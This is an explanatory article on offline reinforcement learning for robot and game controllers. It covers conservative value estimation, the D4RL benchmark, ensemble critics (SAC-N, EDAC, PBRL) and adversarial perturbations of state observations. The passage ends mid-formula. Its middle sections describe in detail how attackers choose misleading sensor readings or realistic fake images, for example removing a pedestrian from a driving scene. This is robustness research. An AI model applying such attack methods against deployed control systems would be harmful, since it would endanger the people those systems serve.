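# Conservative smoothing and adversarial state perturbations in offline reinforcement learning

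## Offline reinforcement learning and misread states

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on previously collected records of behaviour and gathers no more data during training, as defined in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). This is appealing in robotics, driving and medicine, where ordinary reinforcement learning would require trial and error on real machines, roads or patients. Hospitals and car fleets already hold large logs of decisions and their outcomes.

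Offline training offers no chance to check a guess by trying it. Most offline methods are therefore pessimistic, meaning that they mark down actions the recorded data barely covers. This guards against overestimating those actions, but it does much less about errors that arise once the trained program is in use. If a sensor drifts or an attacker tampers with its signal, the program acts on a slightly wrong picture of its situation. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) proposed conservative smoothing in *RORL* to deal with both kinds of error in one training procedure.

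### States, values and the Bellman target

A reinforcement learning problem unfolds in steps. At each step the program is in some state $s$, which for a walking robot is a list of joint angles and speeds. It takes an action $a$, such as a torque at each joint, receives a number $r$ called the reward, and arrives in a next state $s'$. The dynamics are the rule, possibly with some chance in it, that fixes $s'$ given $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: for each state it gives a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a|s)$. The aim is a policy with the largest expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

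$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much.

Many methods train a second network alongside the policy, the critic or Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An offline dataset consists of single recorded steps $(s, a, r, s')$, and no single step contains a whole return. Training gets round this with the Bellman target:

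$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')$$

The target $y$ combines the recorded reward with the critic's own estimate at the next state, which approximates all later rewards. Training alternates between moving $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$, by reducing the squared difference between them, and moving the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. Methods that train both a critic and a policy are called actor-critic methods. The standard one, soft actor-critic (SAC), also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

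The dataset supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but $a'$ comes from the policy being trained, which may well choose an action that nobody ever tried in $s'$.

### How untried actions come to look good

Suppose a state has five possible actions, each of which pays a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each action is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The dataset contains only one of the five. The critic correctly values that action at 100 and values the other four at 97, 99, 101 and 103. These errors average zero, so the critic starts with no optimistic bias.

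But the policy picks the highest estimate, so the target for the recorded action becomes $1 + 0.99 \times 103 = 102.97$, and training raises the only value that was correct. Because a neural network shares its parameters across actions, the values of the untried actions tend to rise too. If the best of them stays 3 points above the recorded action, the next target is about 105.9, and the recorded action's value keeps rising until it settles at 397, almost four times its correct value, although the initial error was only 3 per cent.

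In online learning, further experience corrects the same overestimate. The policy tries the action rated 103, and that step enters the data with a target of 102.97, slightly below the estimate. With enough repetitions, the excess gradually disappears. This correction doesn't happen offline because the policy can't add that step to the data.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying mistake extrapolation error. They note that the error is not always an overestimate, but choosing the highest value estimate turns it into a lasting upward bias. Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and an actor-critic method called DDPG. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one of them chose the actions that went into the data. The other agent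 did markedly worse in every trial. In another experiment, an offline agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon drifted towards non-expert actions, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

The errors can be very large. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared critics' predicted values with the returns the policies actually obtained. On a medium-quality Hopper dataset, the prediction was still about 26 trillion too high after taking the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard precaution. By comparison, an expert policy on Hopper collects a little over 3,200 in a whole episode.

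### Staying close to the data, or lowering the values

One remedy keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour. BCQ, by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset, uses a second network to adjust them slightly, and picks the one that the critic rates highest. In the example above, the model would propose little besides the recorded action, and that action's value would stay near 100. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) object that methods based on such imitation typically need an accurate estimate of the policy that produced the data, which can be hard to get. They add that earlier offline methods often produce poor solutions that stay too close to the dataset.

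The other remedy leaves the policy free and lowers the values of unsupported actions, meaning those that the dataset does not contain or barely covers. An and colleagues do this through the disagreement of many critics. Kumar and colleagues' CQL, short for conservative Q-learning, does it with a penalty added to the critic's ordinary training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu(\cdot|s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

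Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions that favours those the critic currently rates highest. Minimising the first average lowers the critic's values for those actions. The second average is subtracted, so minimising the whole expression raises the values of actions recorded in the dataset. Where $\mu$ matches the distribution of actions in the data, the two effects cancel.

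For a critic that is simply a table, with one entry per state and action, the effect has an exact form. Let $\beta(a|s)$ be the frequency of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$. With the squared error halved, as Kumar and colleagues write it, the loss is smallest at

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

where $y$ is now the average target. An action that $\mu$ picks half the time and the data contain a tenth of the time loses $4\alpha$. One that makes up 80 per cent of the data and that $\mu$ picks 40 per cent of the time gains $\alpha/2$.

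Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, and with high probability, the policy's average value under this critic does not exceed its true value at any state in the dataset. The basic proof assumes that values are stored in a table and that every action has some chance of appearing in the dataset. They extend it to linear critics and some neural networks, but leave the general case of deep networks open. In practice, the penalty prevented overestimation on the Hopper dataset that had produced the 26 trillion, where CQL's prediction was 7.48 too low. Without the second average, which raises the values of recorded actions, the prediction was 156.70 too low.

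### The D4RL benchmark

To compare such methods researchers need common data, and most of them use the collection that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released. It is still current: Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, test a new conservative method on it. D4RL includes mazes, a robot hand and driving, but the tasks that matter most for conservative smoothing are three simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner. Each comes with several datasets:

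- *random*: steps from a policy with a randomly initialised network
- *medium*: a million steps from an SAC policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early
- *medium-replay*: everything that the training run had stored by the time it reached the medium level
- *medium-expert*: equal amounts of medium and expert data
- *expert*: steps from an expert policy alone

A name such as walker2d-medium gives the robot and the dataset. Since raw returns differ widely between robots, Fu and colleagues rescale them:

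$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A normalised score of 0 corresponds to the average return of uniformly random actions, and 100 to that of an SAC agent trained online. Returns are undiscounted sums of rewards. On HalfCheetah, the SAC agent's return is 12,135, and Fu and colleagues' paired raw and normalised scores imply about −280 for random actions. CQL's raw return of 5,232 when trained on halfcheetah-medium therefore gives a score of 44.4. Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 100 because a policy can do worse than random actions or better than the SAC agent.

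In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, plain SAC scores −4.3 on that dataset when it cannot collect its own data, which is worse than acting at random. Copying the recorded actions scores 36.1. The damage depends on the data. On halfcheetah-random, plain SAC reaches 30.5, not far behind CQL's 35.4, perhaps because random behaviour leaves fewer actions untried.

Two cautions apply to every D4RL score. The first is that researchers commonly tune a method's settings by running it in the simulator, which an offline user could not do. Fu and colleagues warn that this makes results look too optimistic, and they recommended tuning on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and reporting final results on Hopper and a fourth robot, Ant. The second is that the simulator gives the policy the exact state at every step of the standard test, so a policy with a high score could still fail completely when the state reading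 is slightly wrong.

### Acting on the wrong state

The policy reads a state $\hat{s}$, which may differ from the true state $s$, and draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$. The reward and the next state depend on that action and on $s$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised this problem for reinforcement learning in general in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. An error in the coordinates changes the route but not the car's actual position, so a route that would be safe from the reported position may run into a wall from the real one.

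The error needs a limit, because otherwise the reading would carry no information. Yang and colleagues let each coordinate of $\hat{s}$ differ from its value in $s$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation scale, measured in standard deviations of that coordinate in the data. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a joint angle may be off by a tenth of its standard deviation. A policy that withstands the worst $\hat{s}$ within this range at every step will also withstand a faulty sensor whose errors stay within the range.

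An observation perturbation changes the state the policy reads but leaves the training data, the motors and the physics as they were. Similar failures call for different defences. Corrupted training data harm the policy before it is deployed. When an attacker perturbs the actions, the policy reads the true state, but the machine carries out a different action from the one the policy chose. When the dynamics change, for example because a robot is carrying a load, the policy also reads the true state, but the same action has a different effect.

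A pessimistic policy sticks to well-documented actions, but a small misreading of the state can still make it fail, because an action that is well supported in one state may be unsupported in a nearby one. Imagine driving logs from a road with a pillar in the middle. Cars slightly left of the pillar steer left, and cars slightly right of it steer right. Both actions have ample support where they were taken, so CQL's penalty should not lower the value of either. Now suppose a car is slightly left of the pillar, at $s$, but its position is read as slightly right, at $\hat{s}$. The policy steers right, which is well supported at $\hat{s}$ but which no driver in the logs had done at $s$, and the car hits the pillar.

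Some sensitivity is unavoidable where the right action changes sharply between neighbouring states. But a policy trained with CQL can also be sensitive where the right action hardly changes, because CQL's penalty evaluates the critic only at states in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues chose this because computing the Bellman target never requires a value at an unrecorded state, though they add that the policy may well meet unfamiliar states at test time. Their lower bound also covers only dataset states. In a continuous state space, a slightly shifted reading will almost never match a recorded state exactly, so the critic's value and the policy's action there depend on how the networks interpolate between data points, and nothing in the loss requires them to be similar at neighbouring states.

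Yang and colleagues tested how a CQL critic trained on walker2d-medium values states near those in the dataset. They shifted each recorded state by up to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.14 in the way that most changed the policy's actions, and computed the critic's value for the recorded action at the shifted state. Larger shifts moved the values further from the originals. They then attacked the policy as it ran, at a hundred perturbation scales between 0 and 0.15. Its return fell even under small perturbations, while a version of CQL trained with their smoothing loss was more robust, especially at the larger scales.

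A pessimistic critic can therefore be badly uneven between states, at least on this task. Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that conservatism itself can impair robustness, but their example is weak evidence for it because both policies they compare are conservative and differ in the smoothing. Attributing the problem to pessimism would require a comparison with a competent policy trained without it. Plain SAC is not competent enough, since it scores 0.9 on walker2d-medium in Kumar and colleagues' experiments even with unperturbed observations.

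## How observation attacks are built and scored

Testing a policy against misread states requires choosing the misreadings. Zhang and colleagues describe that choice with a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). A Markov decision process is the formal name for an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, here with rewards $R$ and transition probabilities $p$. For every state $s$, the SA-MDP adds a set $B(s)$ of the readings an adversary may show the policy when the true state is $s$. At each step, the adversary observes $s$ and picks the reading $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$.

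For a fixed policy, the worst return that any adversary can force has an exact definition:

$$\tilde{V}(s)=\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde{V}(s')\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to $\tilde{V}$ from any starting guess. They also give a three-state example in which the best policy for the ordinary problem earns no reward under the worst readings, while a policy that acts at random still earns some because its actions don't depend on the reading. A computer can solve the equation when there are only a handful of states, but a walking robot has a continuum of states and readings, so practical attacks only approximate the minimum.

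### What the perturbation scale means physically

Both Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of set on their simulated robots:

$$B(s)=\big\{\hat{s}:\ \max_i|\hat{s}_i-s_i|\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

This is an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is shaped like a box. Since $\varepsilon$ is measured in standard deviations, an error of $\varepsilon$ in coordinate $i$ is $\varepsilon\sigma_i$ in physical units, where $\sigma_i$ is that coordinate's standard deviation.

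Suppose a knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.3 radians and the knee's angular velocity has a standard deviation of 4 radians per second. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack can shift the observed angle by up to 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, and the observed velocity by up to 0.4 radians per second, or 23 degrees per second. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the top of the range in Yang and colleagues' attack experiments, the limits are 5.2 degrees and 69 degrees per second. The same $\varepsilon$ can allow different physical errors on different datasets, because varied behaviour gives larger standard deviations than uniform behaviour.

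The limit also applies to each coordinate separately, so an attacker may shift all 17 coordinates of Walker2d's observation by the full limit at once, even into combinations the robot's body could never produce.

### Random noise, action diff and min Q

Yang and colleagues use three rules for choosing $\hat{s}$. The random attack draws $\hat{s}$ uniformly from the box and needs no knowledge of the policy. Of their tests, this one is the closest to ordinary sensor noise.

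The action diff attack looks for the reading that changes the policy's action distribution most:

$$\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_J\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big),\qquad D_J(P\|Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{KL}(P\|Q)+D_{KL}(Q\|P)\big]$$

Here $D_{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P(a)/Q(a))$ over actions drawn from $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value, so Jeffreys divergence $D_J$ averages both directions to make the measure symmetric. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$, $D_J$ equals $(\mu-\hat\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If a reading moves the average torque from 0.5 to 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the divergence is 2. For a noisier policy with $\sigma = 0.4$, the same shift gives a divergence of 0.5.

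The action diff attack needs the true state and the policy, but no critic. Its weakness is that a large change in action may do little harm, while a small one at the wrong moment may topple the robot. A theorem discussed later justifies the attack by bounding the total damage in terms of the largest change in the action distribution.

The min Q attack uses the critic to estimate harm directly:

$$\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} Q\big(s,\pi(\hat{s})\big)$$

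In this formula, the policy acts on the false reading $\hat{s}$, and the critic rates the resulting action in the true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier version by Pattanaik and co-workers followed the gradient of $Q(\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s}))$ instead, which rates the action in a state that the environment isn't in. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful. When a method has several critics, Yang and colleagues average the critics' estimates.

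A min Q attacker needs access to the true state, the policy and the critic, which Yang and colleagues concede is a strong assumption for many real-world settings. Offline training also limits what the critic can learn about harmful actions. In the pillar example, the attacker wants the car to steer right when it is really on the left, but no driver in the logs did that, so the critic's value for the action is an extrapolation. A pessimistic critic gives low values to unsupported actions whether or not they are dangerous, so the attack may push the policy towards an unfamiliar but harmless action and miss one that would cause a crash.

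### Searching the box

Action diff and min Q are the attacker's objectives, and the attacker still needs a search method to find a reading that scores well on them. Yang and colleagues' simpler search samples 50 readings uniformly from the box, computes the objective for each and keeps the best. This is a zeroth-order search, meaning it uses only the objective's values, not its gradients.

The "mixed-order" search combines sampling with gradients. It draws 20 starting points uniformly from the box and takes 10 gradient steps of size $\varepsilon/10$ from each. After every step it clips the reading, which moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the edge. The attacker then uses the best reading found. Action diff needs the random starts because the two action distributions are identical at $\hat{s}=s$. The divergence is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero,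 so a gradient search that began at the true state would never move.

To see how much the search can matter in 17 dimensions, suppose the objective rises linearly and equally steeply along every coordinate. The best reading is then a corner of the box, and 50 random samples are very unlikely to come near it. On average, the best of them achieves about a third of the possible increase. If each gradient step moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon/10$ in the right direction, the best of 20 starts achieves about nine-tenths. Real networks are not linear, but Yang and colleagues' results point the same way. On walker2d-medium, RORL's average return under action diff is 91.0 with the 50 samples and 56.9 with the mixed-order search.

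### How a failed attack can look like robustness

Both tests in that comparison used the same policy, and only the search had improved. Apart from sampling error, the return under any attack is at least as high as under the worst possible attack, so a high return may mean that the policy is robust or that the attack failed to find the most damaging perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues trained a Walker2d policy online with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, without any defence. It earned 4,619.5 without an attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it earned 4,480.0 under random noise, 4,469.1 under an attack much like action diff, and 4,589.3 under an attack based on the critic. A tester who used only these three would have reported a loss of at most about 3 per cent. Under Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa attack, with the same limit on the readings, the policy earned 913.7, a loss of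 80 per cent.

The critic attack failed partly because PPO learns $V(s)$, the value of being in a state, but not $Q(s,a)$. The attacker therefore looked for readings with a low $V(\hat{s})$. But a reading that resembles a bad situation doesn't necessarily cause a bad action. For example, a robot whose altered readings show it falling may respond with a sensible correction. Even where a Q-function exists, it may be inaccurate, or so uneven that its gradient points the wrong way.

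In Robust Sarsa, the attacker runs the finished policy, records what happens and fits a new Q-function to those records, so the attack doesn't rely on the critic from training. A penalty keeps the new critic from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, which makes its gradients more useful for the search. The attacker then applies the corrected min Q formula with this critic.

No single attack is reliably the strongest. The action-difference attack alone cut an undefended policy's reward from 5,270.6 to 1,140.3 on Humanoid, a more complex robot, but barely affected Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues therefore run five attacks and judge each policy by its lowest result. Yang and colleagues also run five: random noise, plus the action-difference and min Q attacks with each of the two searches. They attack each method through its own critics, so a method with misleading critics may look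 more robust than it is. They check for this by exchanging the critics, which is covered with the benchmark results.

### The robust score and its weighted version

Attacking a policy at many perturbation scales produces a curve of returns. At each scale Yang and colleagues run ten episodes of 1,000 steps, and they average the normalised returns over four training runs with different random seeds. To compare whole curves, they define two scores. Let $R_1,\dots,R_N$ be the returns at $N$ increasing scales. Then

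$$\text{robust score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i,\qquad \text{weighted robust score}=\frac{2}{N(N+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}i\,R_i$$

The robust score is a plain average. The weighted version counts the return at the second scale twice, at the third scale three times, and so on, because larger disturbances often matter more in practice. The factor in front makes the weights add up to 1.

Take a policy whose returns are 100, 80 and 30 at three rising scales. Its robust score is $(100+80+30)/3 = 70$. Its weighted robust score is

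$$\frac{2}{3\times 4}\,(1\times100+2\times80+3\times30)=\frac{350}{6}\approx 58.3$$

A policy that earns 70 at every scale has the same robust score but a weighted score of 70. The plain average can therefore be the same for a strong policy that collapses and a mediocre one that holds steady.

Both scores also depend on the range of attack scales. Without the largest scale in the example, the collapsing policy would score 90 and clearly beat the steady one. Both scores measure the level of the return rather than the share of it that the policy keeps under attack, so a method can raise them just by having a better clean score.

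Averaging over the five attacks makes the test even more lenient. RORL averages 71.2 on walker2d-medium but scores 43.3 under the min Q attack with mixed-order search. The lower score is the relevant one for a claim about adversaries, because they can choose their method.

### Adversaries that plan ahead

Action diff and min Q choose the reading for each step separately. Min Q takes the future into account through the critic, but the critic estimates the return assuming that the policy reads every later state correctly. An attacker that can also alter later readings can do more damage by planning across steps, for instance by gradually pushing a robot off balance with readings that each do little harm on their own.

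Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, train such an attacker with reinforcement learning. If the victim's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat the policy and the environment as one larger environment. The adversary's state is the true state $s$, its action is the reading $\hat{s}$, and its reward is $-r$ whenever the victim receives $r$, so maximising its own return minimises the victim's. Solving this problem exactly gives the worst adversary of the SA-MDP. In practice, a neural network outputs a shift, and the attack trims the shifted state to fit inside $B(s)$.

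This attacker needs no gradients from the victim, but it has to run the victim through many episodes while it learns. The Robust Sarsa attack almost completely stopped two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, leaving them with less than a tenth of their normal reward. The learned adversary made the same robots run backwards and earn large negative rewards.

The same paper, usually called ATLA after its training method, includes an example with no neural network. An agent on a grid receives +1 for reaching a target and −1 for stepping into a trap, and the adversary may report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. The agent follows a policy stored as an exactly computed table. It reaches the target when the readings are correct, but under the optimal adversary it repeatedly walks into a trap. Uneven interpolation cannot be the cause, since a table does not interpolate.

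*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same weakness with two bridges over a valley, a short narrow one and a long wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. Making a policy act similarly on neighbouring readings doesn't by itself lead it to choose the wide bridge.

Learning a full perturbation is hard when the observation is an image with thousands of pixels. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) splits the task in two with an attack called PA-AD. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning on the reward $-r$, chooses the direction in which to push the victim's policy. An "actor" then uses the gradient of the victim's network to compute a small change in the observation that pushes the policy that way. The director can plan over many steps without choosing every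 pixel, but the attacker now needs access to the victim's gradients. The paper acknowledges that with finite training, neither PA-AD nor the earlier learned adversary is guaranteed to find the optimal attack.

Yang and colleagues did not test RORL against an adversary trained on returns from whole episodes. Their attacks choose each perturbed observation separately, so an adversary that plans ahead could lower RORL's scores further.

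### Attacks that change what an image shows

All the attacks described so far keep the reading inside a small box. With images, this limit often means that the pixels become noisy but the content doesn't change, so a pedestrian in the picture remains visible. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the box and instead requires the false image to look realistic. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps.

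The model learns from ordinary play to generate the next frame from the four preceding frames and actions. The attack adjusts each denoising step in two ways. The first adjustment lowers $Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))$, the quantity in the min Q attack. The second lowers the error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal frames. The autoencoder rebuilds strange images poorly, so lowering its error keeps the false frame realistic.

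SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, and can remove a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate street scene. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames the agent has already seen, and can produce a consistent sequence in which the car appears to have already passed the crossing.

Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with earlier attacks in the Atari game Freeway. The victim used DP-DQN, a defence that cleans observations with its own diffusion model. An undefended agent scores 34.1 when it is not attacked.

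| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Steps with a changed action | Autoencoder error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD (gradient steps), pixel limit 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 |
| PA-AD, pixel limit 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 |

Rotating the image changed the agent's action more often than SHIFT-O did but reduced its reward much less. This again shows the weakness of action diff, since how often or how far the actions change is a poor guide to how much reward the agent loses.

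The attack was less effective in some other settings. When Sun and colleagues limited SHIFT-O to a quarter of the steps in the game Doom, an agent with another diffusion-based defence, DMBP, still scored 65.4, compared with 75.4 for an undefended agent without an attack. Both versions could also be detected, because SHIFT-O may make an object vanish abruptly between frames, and a single true image would reveal that SHIFT-I's sequence is false. The attacker must know the policy, any defence, and the true state in real time.

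Sun and colleagues did not test RORL. They attacked agents that observe images, whereas Yang and colleagues' robots observe joint angles and speeds. RORL's training also covers only readings within a small box. The closest equivalent attack on Walker2d would use a false sequence of joint readings, possibly far outside that box, that is physically consistent from one step to the next.

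## Pessimism from ensembles of critics: SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL

CQL decides how far to lower an action's value by comparing how often the data contain it with how often a value-seeking distribution picks it. An and colleagues use a different signal, the disagreement among several critics. Their simpler method, SAC-N, is soft actor-critic with $N$ critics instead of the usual two. The critics share one architecture and train on the same data, but start from different random weights. One round of training goes as follows:

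1. Draw a batch of recorded steps $(s,a,r,s')$ and let the policy choose an action $a'$ in each $s'$.
2. Compute every critic's value for $(s',a')$, using slowly updated copies $\bar{Q}_j$ of the critics to keep training stable, and take the lowest.
3. Form a single target for all the critics: $y=r+\gamma\min_{j}\bar{Q}_j(s',a')$.
4. Move every critic's $Q_j(s,a)$ towards $y$.
5. Move the policy towards actions for which $\min_j Q_j(s,a)$ is high.

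Steps 3 and 5 also include SAC's usual entropy bonus, which the formulas here omit. The procedure does not estimate the policy that collected the data. All the critics fit the same targets on recorded state-action pairs, so their values converge there. For actions missing from the data, nothing makes the critics agree, and differences from their random initializations persist. The minimum across critics is therefore close to their average for recorded actions and well below it for many unsupported ones.

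### The minimum as a confidence bound

Suppose the critics' values for a pair $(s,a)$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An and colleagues use a standard approximation for the expected lowest draw:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s,a)\Big]\approx m(s,a)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma(s,a)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the number 3.14159…, not the policy, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. The minimum thus resembles a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus some multiple of its uncertainty. The multiple is about 0.60 for $N=2$, 1.56 for $N=10$ and 3.03 for $N=500$.

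A recorded action might have value estimates with mean 100 and standard deviation 1, and an untried action might have estimates with mean 103 and standard deviation 5. With two critics, the expected minimum is about 99.4 for the recorded action and 100.0 for the untried one, so the policy prefers the untried action. With ten critics, the expected minimums fall to about 98.4 and 95.2, so the policy prefers the recorded action.

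However, the multiple grows slowly, and going from 10 critics to 500 doesn't quite double it. Because the penalty is proportional to $\sigma$, even 500 critics apply almost no penalty where they happen to agree.

An and colleagues checked the idea by training SAC-10 on halfcheetah-medium and comparing recorded actions with uniformly random ones. Throughout training, the gap between the critics' average and minimum estimates was much larger for the random actions, and it closely tracked the standard deviation of the estimates. Adding critics increased the difference in this gap between random and recorded actions.

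### Why some directions escape the penalty

On hopper-medium, SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably. An and colleagues trace this to the critics' action-gradients $\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)$, which measure how each critic's value changes as the action moves away from a recorded one. SAC-N performed worse when these gradients pointed in similar directions.

To see why, assume that the critics agree exactly at the recorded action $a$ and are roughly linear around it. After a step of length $k$ in direction $w$, the variance of their values is

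$$\operatorname{Var}_j\big[Q_j(s,a+kw)\big]\approx k^2\,w^\top\operatorname{Var}_j\big[\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big]\,w$$

So the disagreement about a nearby action depends only on how much the gradients differ along $w$. For example, suppose an action consists of two torques, and four critics have gradients of length 1 that lie 10 and 20 degrees on either side of a common direction. A step of length 1 in the common direction raises the average value by 0.96 and the minimum by 0.94. The minimum therefore barely penalises this step, although no data support it. A sideways step of the same length leaves the average unchanged and lowers the minimum by 0.34.

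An and colleagues prove a general version for gradients scaled to length 1. If the least similar pair has cosine similarity $1-\epsilon$ and the action has $d$ coordinates, the variance in some direction is at most $\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{k^2\epsilon}{d}$. When the gradients are nearly parallel, $\epsilon$ is close to zero, and so is the penalty in that direction.

### How EDAC spreads the gradients

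Their second method, Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), adds a term to the critics' loss that penalises similar gradients at recorded actions:

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\right]$$

The weight $\eta$ sets the strength of the term, and $\eta=0$ reduces the method to SAC-N. If the term spreads the four gradients in the example 90 degrees apart, a policy step of length 1 in any direction lowers at least one critic's value by 0.7 or more, and so lowers the minimum.

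Ideally, the term would raise the variance in the direction where it is smallest. Because that takes a lot of computation, EDAC maximises the total variance over all directions instead. This can leave some directions with no variance. If half the gradients point one way and half the opposite way, the total is as large as it can be, but the critics make identical predictions about small steps perpendicular to the gradients. This may matter less than it seems, because every critic predicts no gain from such a step.

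It helps if the critics disagree about unsupported actions without disagreeing much about recorded ones. A more obvious remedy, rewarding differences between the values themselves, failed when An and colleagues tried it on walker2d-expert. With a small weight on this term, the values overflowed. With the largest weight, the critics' standard deviation was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, and the policy's raw return was 368. EDAC's standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and its raw return was 5,236.

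The weight $\eta$ needs care too. These are EDAC's normalised scores on four Hopper datasets, always with 50 critics:

| Dataset | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=0.5$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=5$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| hopper-random | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| hopper-medium | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| hopper-expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

On the medium and expert data, adding the diversity term raises performance from near-total failure to expert level. On the random data it only lowers performance, likely because a policy trained on poor behaviour has to depart from the recorded actions to improve, and a strong diversity term gives every departure a low estimated value.

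### Scores, ensemble sizes and cost

An and colleagues compared the methods on 18 datasets, six each for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. SAC-N averaged 84.5 and EDAC 85.2, compared with 73.7 for their reproduction of CQL. Plain SAC, which is SAC-N with two critics, averaged 16.2, so most of the improvement comes from adding critics.

EDAC scores only slightly better than SAC-N overall, higher on ten of the datasets and lower on eight. Its advantage is that it needs fewer critics, especially on Hopper, where SAC-N needs 200 to 500. An and colleagues report that EDAC needs fewer than 50 there, although they used 50 for the scores in their main comparison. On most Walker2d datasets, SAC-N uses 20 critics and EDAC uses ten, while on HalfCheetah both use ten. An and colleagues tuned these ensemble sizes and $\eta$ on the benchmark, so the usual caution about D4RL scores applies.

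Large ensembles train faster than one might expect, because a graphics processor evaluates the critics in parallel. On hopper-medium, a thousand training steps took 44.1 seconds with 500 critics, 30.8 seconds with EDAC and 38.2 seconds with CQL. Memory use differed more, at 5.1 gigabytes for the 500 critics and 1.8 for EDAC.

Extra critics do not help every method. When An and colleagues gave CQL 100 critics instead of two, its score on hopper-medium dropped from 61.9 to 43.7. Taking the minimum over many critics may be too pessimistic when CQL already applies its own penalty.

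### PBRL's explicit penalty

SAC-N and EDAC never train the critics directly on the policy's own actions at recorded states. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do. Their method, PBRL, trains ten critics and measures the uncertainty $U(s,a)$ as the standard deviation of their values. For recorded steps, critic $k$ has the target

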